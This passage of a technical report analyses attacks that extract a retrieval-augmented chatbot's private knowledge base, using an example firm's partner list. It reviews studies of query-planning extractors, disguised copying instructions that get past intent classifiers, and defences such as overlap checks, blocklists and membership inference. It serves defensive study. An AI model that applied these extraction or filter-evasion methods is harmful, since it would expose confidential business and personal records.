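The example firm shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose an ideal plan would collect all 400 names in 80 questions. Those questions together would supply every name the greedy rival is still missing, so at least one of them must supply 1/80 or more of the missing names. A question yields fewer new names, or at best the same number, as the rival's list grows, so asking that one now yields at least as many as asking it later in the plan. The greedy rival picks that question or a better one, so each step leaves at most 79/80, or 98.75%, of the missing names uncollected. After 80 questions, at most 37% of the 400 names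 are missing, so the rival has at least 63%.

The calculation is the same as for random draws, so in this example the theorem guarantees the same 254 names. But the theorem also holds when the search favours some records over others. The guarantee is relative to the best strategy, so it becomes weaker if part of the list is out of reach. If 100 of the partners were never retrieved by any question, the best strategy could collect at most 300 names, and the guarantee would fall to about 190.

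### What the extractor has to guess

The greedy strategy requires the true expected gain of each possible question, which the rival cannot observe. It sees only the answers and doesn't know which records a question will bring up before asking it. Golovin and Krause assume the probabilities of the outcomes are known in advance, and they describe methods that tolerate wrong probabilities as an open problem. Nobody can compare every possible question either, because there are infinitely many.

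RAGCrawler estimates how many new records each answer reveals. It adds each answer to a network of things and the relations between them, such as a partner and its town, and uses the network's growth as the estimate. When choosing the next topic, it favours those that have produced growth before, with a bonus for topics it has seldom tried. It also looks for gaps, so if the network contains a specialism for most partners but not for Nidd Retail, Nidd Retail's specialism is a promising subject for a question.

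The estimate can be too low or too high. The network misses partners that the chatbot retrieves but leaves out of its answer. It also grows when an answer adds a specialism and telephone number for a partner the rival already has, or names a company that doesn't exist. The 63% guarantee therefore applies to an ideal greedy extractor, not to RAGCrawler, whose performance only experiments can establish.

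The theorem also concerns retrieved records, not names that appear in answers. Its proof assumes that the system handles each question independently of earlier ones. That assumption is roughly true when the rival opens a new chat for every question, but not in a long conversation, and it would be false if the firm became stricter with someone who had asked many questions.

### The older problem of search forms

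Companies faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Many websites keep a database behind a search form and show only a limited number of matches per search. In *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2012) worked out how few searches a program needs to copy such a database completely. They wanted to help search engines index these sites. Yahoo! Autos, one of their examples, showed at most 1,000 cars per search. Repeating a search could return the same 1,000 cars, so the program had to keep changing its criteria to find the rest.

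For a numerical field such as price, their program starts by searching for all cars. The form shows 1,000 and indicates that there are more. The program finds the middle price among those 1,000, then searches below and above it separately. It keeps splitting each range until the form shows every match. When many cars share the middle price, the program runs a separate search for that exact price. Each split leaves many cars on both sides, so few searches are wasted. For n records, d numerical fields and a form that shows at most k records per search, the number of searches grows at most in proportion to d × n/k.

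Fields such as make or body style are harder because they have no ranges to split. The program may have to try every value, and with two or more such fields it may have to try many combinations. If field i has U<sub>i</sub> possible values, the number of searches is at most

$$\frac{n}{k}\sum_i \min\left\{U_i,\frac{n}{k}\right\}+\sum_i U_i$$

Sheng and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these limits by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Real data was much easier to copy. Their program copied 69,768 car listings from Yahoo! Autos in about 200 searches, when the minimum was 70. In their tests on numerical data, halving k doubled the number of searches. New records arrived at a steady rate until the end, because searches for separate price ranges do not overlap.

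The minimum of n/k and the method of splitting both apply to a chatbot, but the rival loses several advantages that a search form provides:

| | Search form | Example firm's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which records match | Only those that meet the criteria exactly | The five most similar, even if some are in the wrong town |
| Sign that more records exist | The form always gives one | None, unless the answer mentions other partners |
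| Values to search for | Often listed in menus | The rival has to guess towns and trades |
| What the user sees | Complete and accurate entries | Whatever the generator includes, with possible errors |
| New records over time | Steady | Fewer and fewer, as answers overlap |

A program that crawls a form can therefore prove that it has finished, while someone questioning a chatbot never knows for certain. But a chatbot accepts any wording, so the rival can use details that a form would have no field for.

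Sheng and colleagues also found that complete extraction is impossible if more than k records are identical in every searchable field, because the form can always leave the same ones out. When they set k to 64, no program could copy the whole Yahoo! Autos collection, because more than 64 cars were identical in all of those fields.

### What a defender can change

The example firm controls some of the numbers in these calculations, starting with the number of names in an answer:

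| Names per answer | Minimum questions for the whole list | Questions for 95% by random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 59 |
| 5 | 80 | 239 |
| 2 | 200 | 598 |
| 1 | 400 | 1,197 |

Cutting the number of partners in each answer from five to two makes extraction take about two and a half times as long and still allows the referrals that the manager approved. The effect on a real system may be smaller. When Yao and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from five to 20 on a collection of COVID-19 research, coverage after 1,000 questions only roughly doubled, from about 28% to just over 60%, because many of the extra documents were repeats. The firm also has to limit the search itself, because if the search still retrieves five records and the chatbot names two, a follow-up question may bring out the other three.

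Reducing the number of searchable fields can create the case in which Sheng and colleagues found it impossible to extract the full list. Suppose the search accepted only one of nine regions and one of four trades, and always returned the same five partners for each combination. With 36 combinations, the rival could collect at most 180 of the 400 names, no matter how many questions it asked. This works only if the search ignores everything else in the message. If mentioning the customer's size or street changes which five partners come first, the rival can reach the others. The restriction also means that some partners never come up and so get no referrals.

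Limiting the number of questions helps most when the limit is low, because the first questions reveal the most. With random draws and five names per answer, the rival could get 99% of the list with 400 questions, 92% with 200, and 31% with 30. If each answer also named only two partners, 30 questions could reveal at most 60 names, or 15% of the list, however well the rival chose them. To enforce that limit, the firm would have to be able to tell that all 30 questions came from the same rival.

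## What extraction experiments have measured

If each answer named five partners at random, a rival would need 239 questions to get 95% of the example firm's list. To find out how real systems compare, researchers build a RAG system from documents they already have, question it as an outsider would, and count how many of the documents they reach.

### From copied text to ordinary questions

The main methods of 2024 relied on a command to repeat the retrieved text. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes how these methods chose their queries. Zeng and colleagues attached the command to passages from a public web crawl. Zhenting Qi and colleagues (not the Qi team behind the 2026 benchmark) attached it to questions from a public dataset. Neither method adjusted its queries to earlier answers, so much of the text came back more than once. RAG-Thief, by Jiang and colleagues, had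 a language model continue a passage already extracted, then used the continuation as the next query. The program in *Pirates of the RAG* built its queries around keywords.

Wang and colleagues' program, IKEA, asks the chatbot ordinary questions instead of giving it a command. It starts with keywords on the chatbot's subject and writes a question about one of them. After a useful answer, it moves to a related concept some distance from the last question, and it abandons a line of questioning when the answers start to repeat. A language model that made up questions on the subject without this planning reached 45, 37 and 29 different documents per 100 that the search returned on three collections. IKEA reached roughly twice as many on each.

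### How much of a collection the questions reached

Yao and colleagues compared RAGCrawler with IKEA and RAG-Thief. They drew 1,000 documents at random from each of four collections and built a separate system for each sample. The search passed ten documents per question to the generator, and each program could ask 1,000 questions. The researchers repeated the test with four generators: Llama 3.1 8B, Command-R 7B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini. Coverage in this experiment is the share of the 1,000 documents that the search retrieved at least once, whether or not an answer revealed what they said.

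RAGCrawler averaged 66.8% coverage, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. In a longer run with Llama 3.1 8B, Yao and colleagues also counted how many questions RAGCrawler needed to reach 70% coverage. If each question returned ten random documents, reaching 70% would take 120 questions.

| Collection | RAGCrawler | IKEA | RAG-Thief | RAGCrawler's questions for 70% | Multiple of random draws |
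|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 49% | 18% | 10% | 4,040 | 34 |
| Scientific papers (SciDocs) | 65% | 50% | 5% | 1,163 | 10 |
| Consumer health (NFCorpus) | 77% | 52% | 9% | 595 | 5 |
| Patients' questions to doctors | 76% | 64% | 15% | 568 | 5 |

Real extraction was therefore about 5 to 34 times harder than the random-draw formula suggests, even for the best of the three programs. The gap widened towards the end. Random draws would reach 90% after 230 questions, while RAGCrawler needed between 1,753 and 3,330 on three of the collections. On the COVID-19 papers, it had reached only 72.5% after 5,000 questions. IKEA did not reach 90% on any collection within that limit. These results fit the earlier point that similarity search returns some records for many different questions and others hardly ever.

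The results depended on the search model. When Yao and colleagues replaced the first one with another, RAGCrawler's coverage of the COVID-19 papers rose from 49% to 77%, while its coverage of NFCorpus fell from 80% to 74%. A firm would therefore have to test its own search to learn how exposed its collection is.

The number of documents returned per question also mattered, with the diminishing returns described earlier. When the search of the COVID-19 papers returned five documents per question, about 6% were ones it had not returned before. At 20 per question, only about 3% were.

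The extractor's own resources made much less difference. RAGCrawler's language model cost between 33 and 53 cents per collection, not counting any fees for the chatbot. A small model that anyone can download did slightly better, averaging 71% coverage against 69% in the same setting. A poor guess at the subject also did little harm in one test. RAGCrawler had to infer the subject of the computer science papers in SciDocs from a single answer and guessed relationship marketing and technology, but its coverage fell only from 66% to 61%.

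RAG-Thief's low average includes a score of zero with GPT-4o mini as the generator, because Yao and colleagues count a refused question as retrieving no documents. Its average rose to 27.5% when a different model wrote its queries. Yao and colleagues also designed RAGCrawler and ran the competing programs with their default settings, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

### Why one program can score both 91% and 46%

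Wang and colleagues report that IKEA extracted over 91% of text chunks, meaning the passages into which a system divides its documents. Yao and colleagues measured 46% for the same program, with almost four times as many questions. The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues calculate what they call extraction efficiency:

$$\text{extraction efficiency}=\frac{\text{different documents retrieved}}{k\times\text{number of questions}}$$

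Documents retrieved for a refused question do not count. The formula does not include the size of the knowledge base, so an extractor scores 100% if the search never returns the same document twice, no matter how much of the collection remains unretrieved.

The 91% figure comes from a collection of about 112,000 medical conversations. IKEA asked 256 questions, and the system gave the generator four documents for each, or 1,024 in all. The 91% therefore cannot be the share of the whole collection that IKEA reached. If it is the share of those 1,024 documents that were unique, IKEA reached about 930 documents, or less than 1% of the collection.

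The two results are closer on a small collection. Wang and colleagues also tested IKEA on about 1,270 entries describing Pokémon, using the same generator but a different search model. Its efficiency was 61%, which corresponds to about 625 different entries, or 49% of the collection. That is near the average coverage that Yao and colleagues found. By Wang and colleagues' measure, efficiency in Yao and colleagues' experiment could not exceed 10%, because the search returned 10,000 documents, counting repeats, from a collection of 1,000. IKEA's 46% coverage there equals an efficiency of 4.6%.

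The definition does not explain every difference. Qi and colleagues used nearly the same ratio, and their 24.5% for IKEA is an average over four collections. Wang and colleagues also tested three of those collections, and IKEA scored 61% to 87% on them. Even if IKEA scored zero on Qi and colleagues' fourth collection, a set of company emails, it averaged only 33% on the other three. The teams' different search models could have contributed to the gap, as could the reranker that Wang and colleagues added, a second model that picks the best documents from the first set of matches.

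*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for comparing extraction methods, calculates a similar ratio. With GPT-5.1 as the generator and 200 questions, IKEA's score ranged from 15% on scientific claims to 68% on financial texts. A program's score therefore means little without the collection, the number of questions and the number of documents per question.

### What the search retrieves and what the answer reveals

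Qi and colleagues argue that earlier studies often mixed up what the search retrieves with what the generator puts into its answer. Their benchmark measures the two separately. The retrieval score is

$$EE^R=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_t R^t\right)\cap D^*\right|}{\sum_t |R^t|}$$

Here R<sup>t</sup> is the set of records retrieved for question t, and D* is the set of records the extractor wants. The denominator includes repeats, so this score, like extraction efficiency, is a ratio per retrieved record, not a measure of coverage.

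The generation score measures how closely each answer matches the retrieved text, in wording or in meaning. A combined score counts only wanted records that the search retrieved and the answer reproduced closely enough to pass a set threshold. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the search returned at least one wanted record and the answer was informative.

Suppose a rival asks the example firm's chatbot 200 questions. The search returns 1,000 records in total, covering 260 different partners, and the answers name 140 of those partners. For 170 of the questions, the answer contains something useful.

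| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score | 260 ÷ 1,000 | 26% |
| Combined score | 140 ÷ 1,000 | 14% |
| Attack success rate | 170 ÷ 200 | 85% |
| Coverage of records retrieved | 260 ÷ 400 | 65% |
| Coverage of names disclosed | 140 ÷ 400 | 35% |

All five numbers describe the same 200 questions. The last number matters most to the firm, but none of these studies reports it for a list of names.

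The difference between retrieval and disclosure can be large. Zhang and colleagues measured both for six methods, using 200 queries each and averaging the results over three kinds of system. These were a plain RAG system, one with a reranker, and one with both a reranker and a rewriter, which rewords the question before the search. The percentages below come from tests on a collection of company emails and are shares of the theoretical maximum, in which every query brings up k new passages.

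| Method | Generator | Passages retrieved | Passages leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' web passages with a copying command | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 72% |
| Same | GPT-5.1 | 87% | 70% |
| Same | o4-mini | 83% | 21% |
| IKEA | Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 23% |
| IKEA | GPT-5.1 | 59% | 15% |

For the copying command, the search returned nearly the same share of passages with each generator, but o4-mini leaked far fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle on most models is getting the generator to output the text, not getting the search to find it. The best method also depends on the generator. The program from *Pirates of the RAG* extracted 88% of the maximum from the emails with Gemini 3 Flash but only 7% with DeepSeek-V3, while RAG-Thief extracted 64% with DeepSeek-V3.

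They also found that total leakage is close to the product of two separate effects, one from the choice of queries and one from the instruction to copy. In the results for IKEA and GPT-5.1, the search returned 58.9% of the maximum, and 27% of the questions triggered a leak. The product is 15.9%, close to the measured 15.4%. If the product rule also held for the example firm, halving the share of answers that named a partner would protect about as many names as halving the number of different partners the search retrieved.

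### Wording, meaning and facts

Researchers disagree about what counts as extracting a record. Coşğun and colleagues try to recover the text itself, and note that IKEA and RAGCrawler instead recover the meaning of the documents. Their program changes some of the words in passages it has already extracted to make new queries, and adds a command to reproduce whatever the search finds. It needs no language model of its own. They report recovering up to 96.9% of a knowledge base within a fixed number of queries, and extracting half of one with up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing methods.

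Extraction methods can rank differently depending on whether a test measures wording or meaning. Wang and colleagues compared IKEA with DGEA, a 2024 method that relies on a hostile command. On the medical conversations, DGEA scored 0.96 out of 1 for wording and IKEA scored 0.28, but for similarity of meaning IKEA scored 0.71 and DGEA 0.57. Qi and colleagues found a wider gap in wording on Vietnamese medical questions. Random word fragments with a copying command reproduced essentially all of the retrieved text, while IKEA reproduced about 2%.

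These studies usually score wording with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose Ravensgill's record is 20 words long and the chatbot replies that Ravensgill Systems in Leeds could help. The answer shares three words with the record, so it reproduces 15% of it. Zhang and colleagues count a leak only above 50%, so they would not count this answer, even though it gives the rival a partner's name and town.

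Similarity of meaning has the opposite weakness. An answer saying that Ravensgill gets a generous discount may be close in meaning to a record that lists a 31% discount, but it leaves out the number a competitor needs. Partner records also share a format and much of their vocabulary, so an answer about Fossgate Stock in York could look similar to the record for Ravensgill in Leeds. For a list, it is better to check separately whether each name, town, discount or date in the answer is exactly right.

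### Whether the collected answers are usable

For each extraction program, Yao and colleagues built a new assistant that used the collected answers as its knowledge base, then asked it roughly 2,000 questions about each of three collections. The assistant built from RAGCrawler's material answered 38% of the questions on the COVID-19 papers, 38% on SciDocs and 53% on NFCorpus, and declined the rest. Its answers were similar in meaning to the original system's, with similarity scores from 0.59 to 0.70, but shared less than a quarter of the wording.

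Coverage did not reliably indicate how useful the extracted material was. IKEA's queries retrieved 51% of the SciDocs sample, yet the assistant built from the answers it collected could respond to fewer than 2% of the questions. Yao and colleagues suggest that the queries concentrated on a limited part of the collection. The answers may also have left out much of what the search retrieved.

Wang and colleagues got better results from IKEA's material on the Pokémon collection. A model that could consult the extracted text answered 92% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 17% when an attack had extracted nothing. But a substitute assistant they built from 512 questions, in a test with filters switched on, answered only 43% correctly. The questions in the first test were presumably about entries that IKEA had already reached, while the substitute assistant had to answer questions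 about the whole collection.

These tests check whether the answers contain usable facts, so they matter even to a rival who doesn't want a copy of the chatbot. Even a few partner names are enough to start recruiting, whereas a partial copy of a medical collection fails whenever a patient asks about something it lacks.

### Invented entries

The measures above do not penalize companies the generator invents. Coverage counts only real documents, so an invented partner does not affect it. Qi and colleagues' success rate excludes answers that are not based on a wanted record, but an answer that names one real partner and one invented one still counts as a success.

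The rival therefore also needs to know its precision, the share of collected names that are correct. In the earlier example, 220 of the 300 collected names belonged to current partners, so precision was 73%.

One way to look for false entries is to compare the chatbot's answers with those of a language model that has no access to the firm's records. Wang and colleagues use this method to infer the subject of an unknown knowledge base. They put the same questions to both systems and treat differences between the answers as evidence of what the private documents contain. With partner names, the comparison can identify companies that the ordinary model already associates with the firm. It cannot show whether a name that only the chatbot gives came from a record or was made up.

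Whether a name recurs is more informative. Ravensgill's record stays in the index, so the name should come up again when another customer describes a similar problem in Leeds. An invented name has no such record, although a model may invent the same plausible name twice. Suppose a rival has 280 real names and 20 invented ones, and 90% of the real names but only 10% of the invented ones recur in a second round of questions. Keeping only the names that recur leaves 252 real and two invented, which raises precision from 93% to 99%, but the rival loses 28 real partners and has to ask more questions.

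The check works only in a new conversation, because a model with its earlier answer in context may repeat it. It also misses former partners, whose records recur as reliably as those of current partners until the firm deletes them. Phoning each company or looking at its website would often solve both problems, and a sales team could do this for 300 companies.

The firm has its own reasons to stop its chatbot from inventing partners, since a customer who calls a company that doesn't exist will complain. But a more accurate chatbot also gives a rival a list with fewer invented names, and Zhang and colleagues found that changes that keep answers closer to the retrieved text can increase leakage.

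### From documents to a partner list

If each question retrieved five partners at random, the rival would retrieve 70% of the example firm's list after 96 questions. Yao and colleagues' four systems required between 5 and 34 times as many questions as random draws would. If the firm's search were similar, the experiments suggest that the rival would need roughly 450 to 3,200 questions. That range is for records retrieved, so seeing the same number of names in answers would take more questions.

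The true number is probably near the lower end, or below it. The rival can divide the list by town and trade from the start, while the tested programs had to discover how a set of medical or scientific texts was organised. The list is also smaller than the samples in the experiments, and its records are short enough for the generator to process all five at once.

Paraphrasing also does not protect names. When a chatbot paraphrases a long medical answer, it may drop or blur the details that made the original valuable. But the firm has told its chatbot to give out partner names, and the chatbot cannot reword "Ravensgill Systems" without giving the customer the wrong name. IKEA's low wording scores therefore do not show that the firm's list is safe.

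Qi and colleagues provide some evidence on structured records. They stored the same medical conversations and company emails in three forms: whole documents, fixed-length passages, and short statements linking two things, such as a patient and an illness. They then measured how much private information the search returned per token (typically a word or part of one). The short statements exposed the most and the fixed-length passages the least. A partner record resembles the short statements, since nearly every word in it is a fact about the partner.

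However, that result is a score per token, so short records do well partly because they contain few unimportant words. A higher score does not show that each question reveals a larger share of the collection. The measure also covers only retrieval, so it does not show how many of the private facts would appear in an answer.

Other features of the list could make extraction harder. The partner records share an index with the firm's help articles, so a question about a broken scanner may return articles instead of partners. The records also resemble one another, which may make them hard for the search to separate. The COVID-19 papers, all on one subject, were the hardest of Yao and colleagues' collections to extract, although changing the search model removed much of the difficulty. The similarity would also cause problems for some extraction programs. Coşğun and colleagues' program discards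 any passage too close in meaning to one it already has, so it might discard Fossgate's record as a copy of Ravensgill's.

Another limit is that most of the systems in these experiments used small models or models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues' main tests include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are more recent but still older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models follow instructions better, and Zhang and colleagues found that this ability goes along with greater leakage, though their finding mainly reflects obedience to commands to copy text. When Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with two small open models, the GPT models reproduced more text on command, but all four leaked similar amounts in response to IKEA's ordinary questions.

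## What filters on questions and answers can and cannot stop

A firm that worries about leaking its partner list will probably try filters first, because it can add them to a working chatbot without reorganising its records. Each filter acts at a different point between the question and the finished answer.

| Filter | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | The question, before the search | Rejects questions that look like attempts to copy data |
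| Secrecy instruction | Nothing by itself, since it is part of the prompt | Tells the generator what to withhold |
| Minimum similarity | The match score of each record | Drops weak matches, even if fewer than k remain |
| Summarising | The retrieved text | Condenses it instead of quoting it |
| Overlap check | The answer and the retrieved records | Blocks answers that repeat too much of the records' wording |
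| Name blocklist | The answer and a list of forbidden names | Blocks or edits answers that contain a listed name |

Overlap checks and blocklists are output filters, which block or edit a finished answer before the user sees it.

### Filters on the question

An intent classifier is usually a second language model that judges whether a question is an attempt to extract data. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, the classifier ends the exchange before the search runs if it detects such an attempt. It rejected most questions that contained a command to copy out the retrieved text, but it did not stop the IKEA attack, which uses ordinary questions with no such command.

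Yao and colleagues ran a similar classifier on the questions from their own program, RAGCrawler, and it flagged 1.07% of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of customers' questions would flag customers about as often as it flagged RAGCrawler.

Wang and colleagues combined an intent classifier, a keyword filter and a defensive instruction added to each question. In a separate test, they used an overlap check on the answers. The table compares IKEA with DGEA, an older method that relies on a hostile command. The percentages show extraction efficiency, which is the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total number returned, over 256 questions.

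| Collection | IKEA, no filter | IKEA, question filters | IKEA, overlap check | DGEA, no filter | DGEA, question filters | DGEA, overlap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 87% | 88% | 85% | 41% | 0% | 4% |
| Harry Potter | 67% | 65% | 68% | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pokémon | 61% | 56% | 58% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Passages on many topics | 65% | 63% | 64% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Legal contracts | 58% | 58% | 57% | 7% | 0% | 6% |

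The question filters stopped DGEA completely but lowered IKEA's results by at most five percentage points. On the contracts, which most resemble a company's own documents, they had no effect on IKEA. The filters also made the system slightly worse for honest users. On the Pokémon collection, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to 92%, and the similarity of its written answers to the correct ones fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

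A classifier can also miss a command if the attacker disguises it. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier that removes hostile instructions and passes on the rest of the question. On a collection of financial texts, it reduced leakage from six existing attacks to 2% or less of the theoretical maximum. Without it, one of those attacks had reached 57.5%. The researchers then wrote new instructions that presented copying the texts as part of a reasoning task, and one of these leaked 59.6% of the maximum with the classifier still running.

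Zhang and colleagues added a copying command to IKEA, one of the six methods, so that they could score it in the same way as the others. IKEA's fall from 13.6% to 0.3% therefore shows that the classifier recognises the command, but not whether it recognises ordinary questions. The IKEA leakage figures given earlier for company emails come from the same framework and were also measured with the command added.

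Specialised detectors have not done much better. Wang and colleagues tested one based on ControlNET, a firewall designed for RAG systems. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of honest questions, it caught 99% of the questions from DGEA and RAG-Thief but only 11% of IKEA's. Another detector, which looked for patterns across a sequence of questions, caught 24% of IKEA's. If the example firm's chatbot received 1,000 questions from customers and 100 from a rival using IKEA, the firewall at the same setting would stop about 100 of the customers' questions and 11 of the rival's.

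Some systems rewrite each question before the search, partly to clarify it and partly to remove hostile text. In tests by Yao and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, rewriting raised RAGCrawler's average share of the records from 69% to 74%. RAG-Thief's share rose from 15% to 58%, because rewriting removed its obvious commands and left a clearer search query. On patients' questions to doctors, however, RAGCrawler's share fell from 81% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewriting increased the number of different records retrieved, and that it particularly helped badly planned methods. A firm that adds rewriting as a safeguard may therefore make its records easier to collect.

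### Refusals by the model

The generator's own training can also act as a filter. In tests by Yao and colleagues, RAG-Thief scored zero against GPT-4o mini because the model's built-in safeguards led it to refuse. RAGCrawler still retrieved between 46.5% and 79.9% of the documents with this model, averaging 60%. Its averages with the other three generators were 66% to 72%, so the safeguards may have reduced the share it retrieved a little.

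These refusals seem to depend on familiar warning signs in the wording. Qi and colleagues compared several commands to copy the retrieved text and found that a plain request to repeat it succeeded more often than the same request preceded by an order to ignore earlier instructions. The added order often triggered a refusal. A question about a broken scanner contains no such warning sign.

A secrecy instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions the firm gives the model, extends this to information that training does not cover. Qi and colleagues told the model not to reveal raw or private information from the retrieved documents. Most extraction methods then succeeded less often and extracted less text, but IKEA was again the exception. Qi and colleagues suggest that its questions lead to answers that look less sensitive, so the model is less likely to withhold them. For the example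 firm, such an instruction is still more useful for protecting discounts and renewal dates than partner names.

### Weak matches and summaries

A minimum similarity score prevents the search from returning records that barely match the question. It works well against methods such as DGEA, which tries to reach unexplored parts of the collection with strings of words that don't resemble real questions. On medical conversations, Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's matches had similarity scores of around 0.2, while IKEA's were around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removed many of DGEA's results and few of IKEA's.

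A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all extraction by every method. But as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the system became much worse at finding the right documents for ordinary users. IKEA's questions match the records about as well as ordinary users' questions do, so a threshold that excludes IKEA's questions will tend to exclude theirs too.

With the threshold in place, DGEA's retrieval score, averaged over four collections, fell from 60.9% to 24.0%, while IKEA's rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. The score is a ratio per record returned, so it can rise when the threshold removes repeats, even if IKEA reaches no more records.

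For the example firm, a strict threshold would also remove near matches, such as the three Manchester partners that came up for clothes shops in Cheshire. The rival would lose little and would learn more clearly that the firm has no other clothing specialists in Cheshire. A question about Shetland might return no partners, which is useful to a rival looking for places where the firm is weak.

Wang and colleagues tried adding bad matches instead of removing them, by replacing some of the retrieved documents with randomly chosen irrelevant ones. Replacing 10% cut IKEA's efficiency on the Pokémon collection from 61% to 13%, but the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to zero. As reported, the defence harms customers at least as much as it harms a rival. It is hard to see why so small a change would ruin every answer, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a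 firm relies on the result.

Summarising takes place after the search has retrieved documents. Qi and colleagues instructed the generator to summarise those documents and include only what the question required. On Vietnamese medical questions, this cut the share of wording that a copying command reproduced from 100% to about 4%, but on Chinese medical conversations the share fell only from 61% to 36%. It had little effect on which documents the search returned. Zhang and colleagues placed a separate summarising model between the search and the generator, which reduced leakage but also made the answers less faithful to the documents.

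Like a paraphrase, a summary can't hide a partner's name from a customer who needs it, but it could protect the other fields. If the summariser drops the discount and renewal date before the generator receives the record, the generator can't mention them by accident. But if a user asks when Ravensgill's contract ends, a summary written to answer that question will include the date.

A firm can also reword its documents before anyone asks a question. Qi and colleagues tested SAGE, which replaces the whole knowledge base with a rewritten version, and found that it limited leakage more than summarising or a secrecy instruction did. Rewriting about 1,300 Pokémon entries cost $1.60, but they estimated that rewriting 517,000 company emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. The example firm could probably rewrite 400 short records for less than a dollar, but the rewritten records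 would still contain the names.

### Overlap checks on answers

An overlap check compares the finished answer with the retrieved records and blocks it if too much of the wording matches. Wang and colleagues blocked answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. As the earlier table shows, this usually made DGEA much less effective but hardly affected IKEA. The check wasn't fully reliable against copying either, since RAG-Thief's efficiency on medical conversations was 29% without it and 36% with it.

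Zhang and colleagues used the same threshold with a version of ROUGE-L called the F-score. It combines recall, the share of the record that appears in the answer, with precision, the share of the answer that comes from the record:

$$F=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The earlier reply that named Ravensgill Systems in Leeds reproduced 15% of the record (its recall). If the reply has eight words, three of them from the record, its precision is 37.5% and its F-score is 0.21, so it easily passes the filter. Adding the 31% discount would give the rival valuable information but raise the score only slightly.

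The F-score can also miss a complete copy. If a 100-word answer contains all 20 words of Ravensgill's record, recall is 100% but precision is only 20%, so the F-score is 0.33 and the answer would pass a filter that compared it with one record at a time. Zhang and colleagues avoid the F-score when measuring leakage because extra words in an answer would make the leak look smaller. When they added their overlap check to the intent classifier, leakage from the disguised instruction fell from 59.6% to 26.5% of the theoretical maximum, so a good deal of copied text still got past both filters.

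A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem for a partner list, because one low enough to block a partner's name and town would also block the approved referrals.

### A blocklist of partner names

The 400 partner names are a fixed set of strings, so the firm can list exactly what to block. A blocklist filter compares each draft answer with the names and blocks the answer if it contains one. The check doesn't depend on the user's intentions, so it works the same way whether the name came from a hostile command, a persuasive story or an ordinary question. It will always catch "Ravensgill Systems" if the name appears in the answer exactly as it does on the list.

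This also makes the filter a poor fit for a chatbot that recommends partners, because it would block the Leeds referral. The firm could allow answers with one or two names, but then the rival could collect the list from those answers. A partial blocklist is more practical. If 150 partners want referrals and 250 do not, the firm can let the chatbot name the 150 and block only the other 250 names.

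Even a blocklist with all 400 names would miss answers that identify a partner without naming it. Suppose a customer asks who could install a till in Ripon, and the chatbot replies that the firm works with a garden-centre specialist next to the racecourse. The rival can find that company on a map. A telephone number or web address identifies it more directly. Those are fixed strings too, so the firm can add them to the blocklist, but it can't list every description.

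Qi and colleagues tested a similar method, VAGUE-GATE, which rewords sensitive details in the retrieved passages before the generator receives them. It gave only moderate protection because most of the surrounding text stayed the same. The result is only indirect evidence about companies, because the tests used the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections and measured similarity of meaning, not whether a reader could identify who or what the passage was about.

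The blocklist would also miss variants of a listed name. An exact search for "Fossgate Stock" does not find "Foss Gate Stock", an abbreviation, or the name in another alphabet. If a user writes in French, "Otterburn Tills" may become "Caisses Otterburn". Some variants will appear by accident, and a rival can ask for others. The firm can catch some of them by ignoring spaces and capital letters, adding common short forms to the list, and allowing for small spelling mistakes.

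Each of these looser rules blocks more legitimate answers. Fossgate is also a street in York, so a rule against that word alone would block directions to a customer's shop there. If a partner were called Beacon, the chatbot might be unable to explain how to track stock with Bluetooth beacons. Even with exact matching, a customer who mentions that Fossgate Stock installed her scanner may get no help with resetting it, because the draft answer repeats the installer's name. Before switching on the blocklist, the firm could run it on a few thousand old support answers to estimate how often this would happen.

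### When a refusal confirms a name

Suppose the firm blocks all 400 names, and a rival asks whether Fossgate Stock is a partner. The generator drafts a reply confirming that Fossgate Stock is a partner, but the filter finds the name on the blocklist and replaces the reply with "I can't share that information." The rival then asks about Pennywell IT, which is not on the list. The chatbot replies that Pennywell is not a partner, and the filter lets the answer through, so the rival can now take any refusal to mean that the company is a partner.

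The rival could get names to ask about from a trade directory. If the directory lists 2,000 companies that install this kind of software, including all 400 partners, the rival can find out which ones are partners with 2,000 confirmation questions, as long as the search finds the right record each time. This takes many more questions than asking for referrals, but it works even though the blocklist never lets a partner's name through.

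Researchers call the general problem of working out whether a particular record is in a collection membership inference. Yao and colleagues describe it as a separate risk for RAG systems because it can reveal that a sensitive record exists. They cite several such attacks, including those in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* by Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) and *Riddle Me This!* by Naseh and colleagues (2025). Most of what is confidential about a partner list is which companies are on it. Fossgate's name, address and trade are public, so the rival only needs to know whether Fossgate is on the list. Extraction scores based on copied text or retrieved records do not measure this leak, since a bare "no" contains no text from any record but still removes a company from the rival's search.

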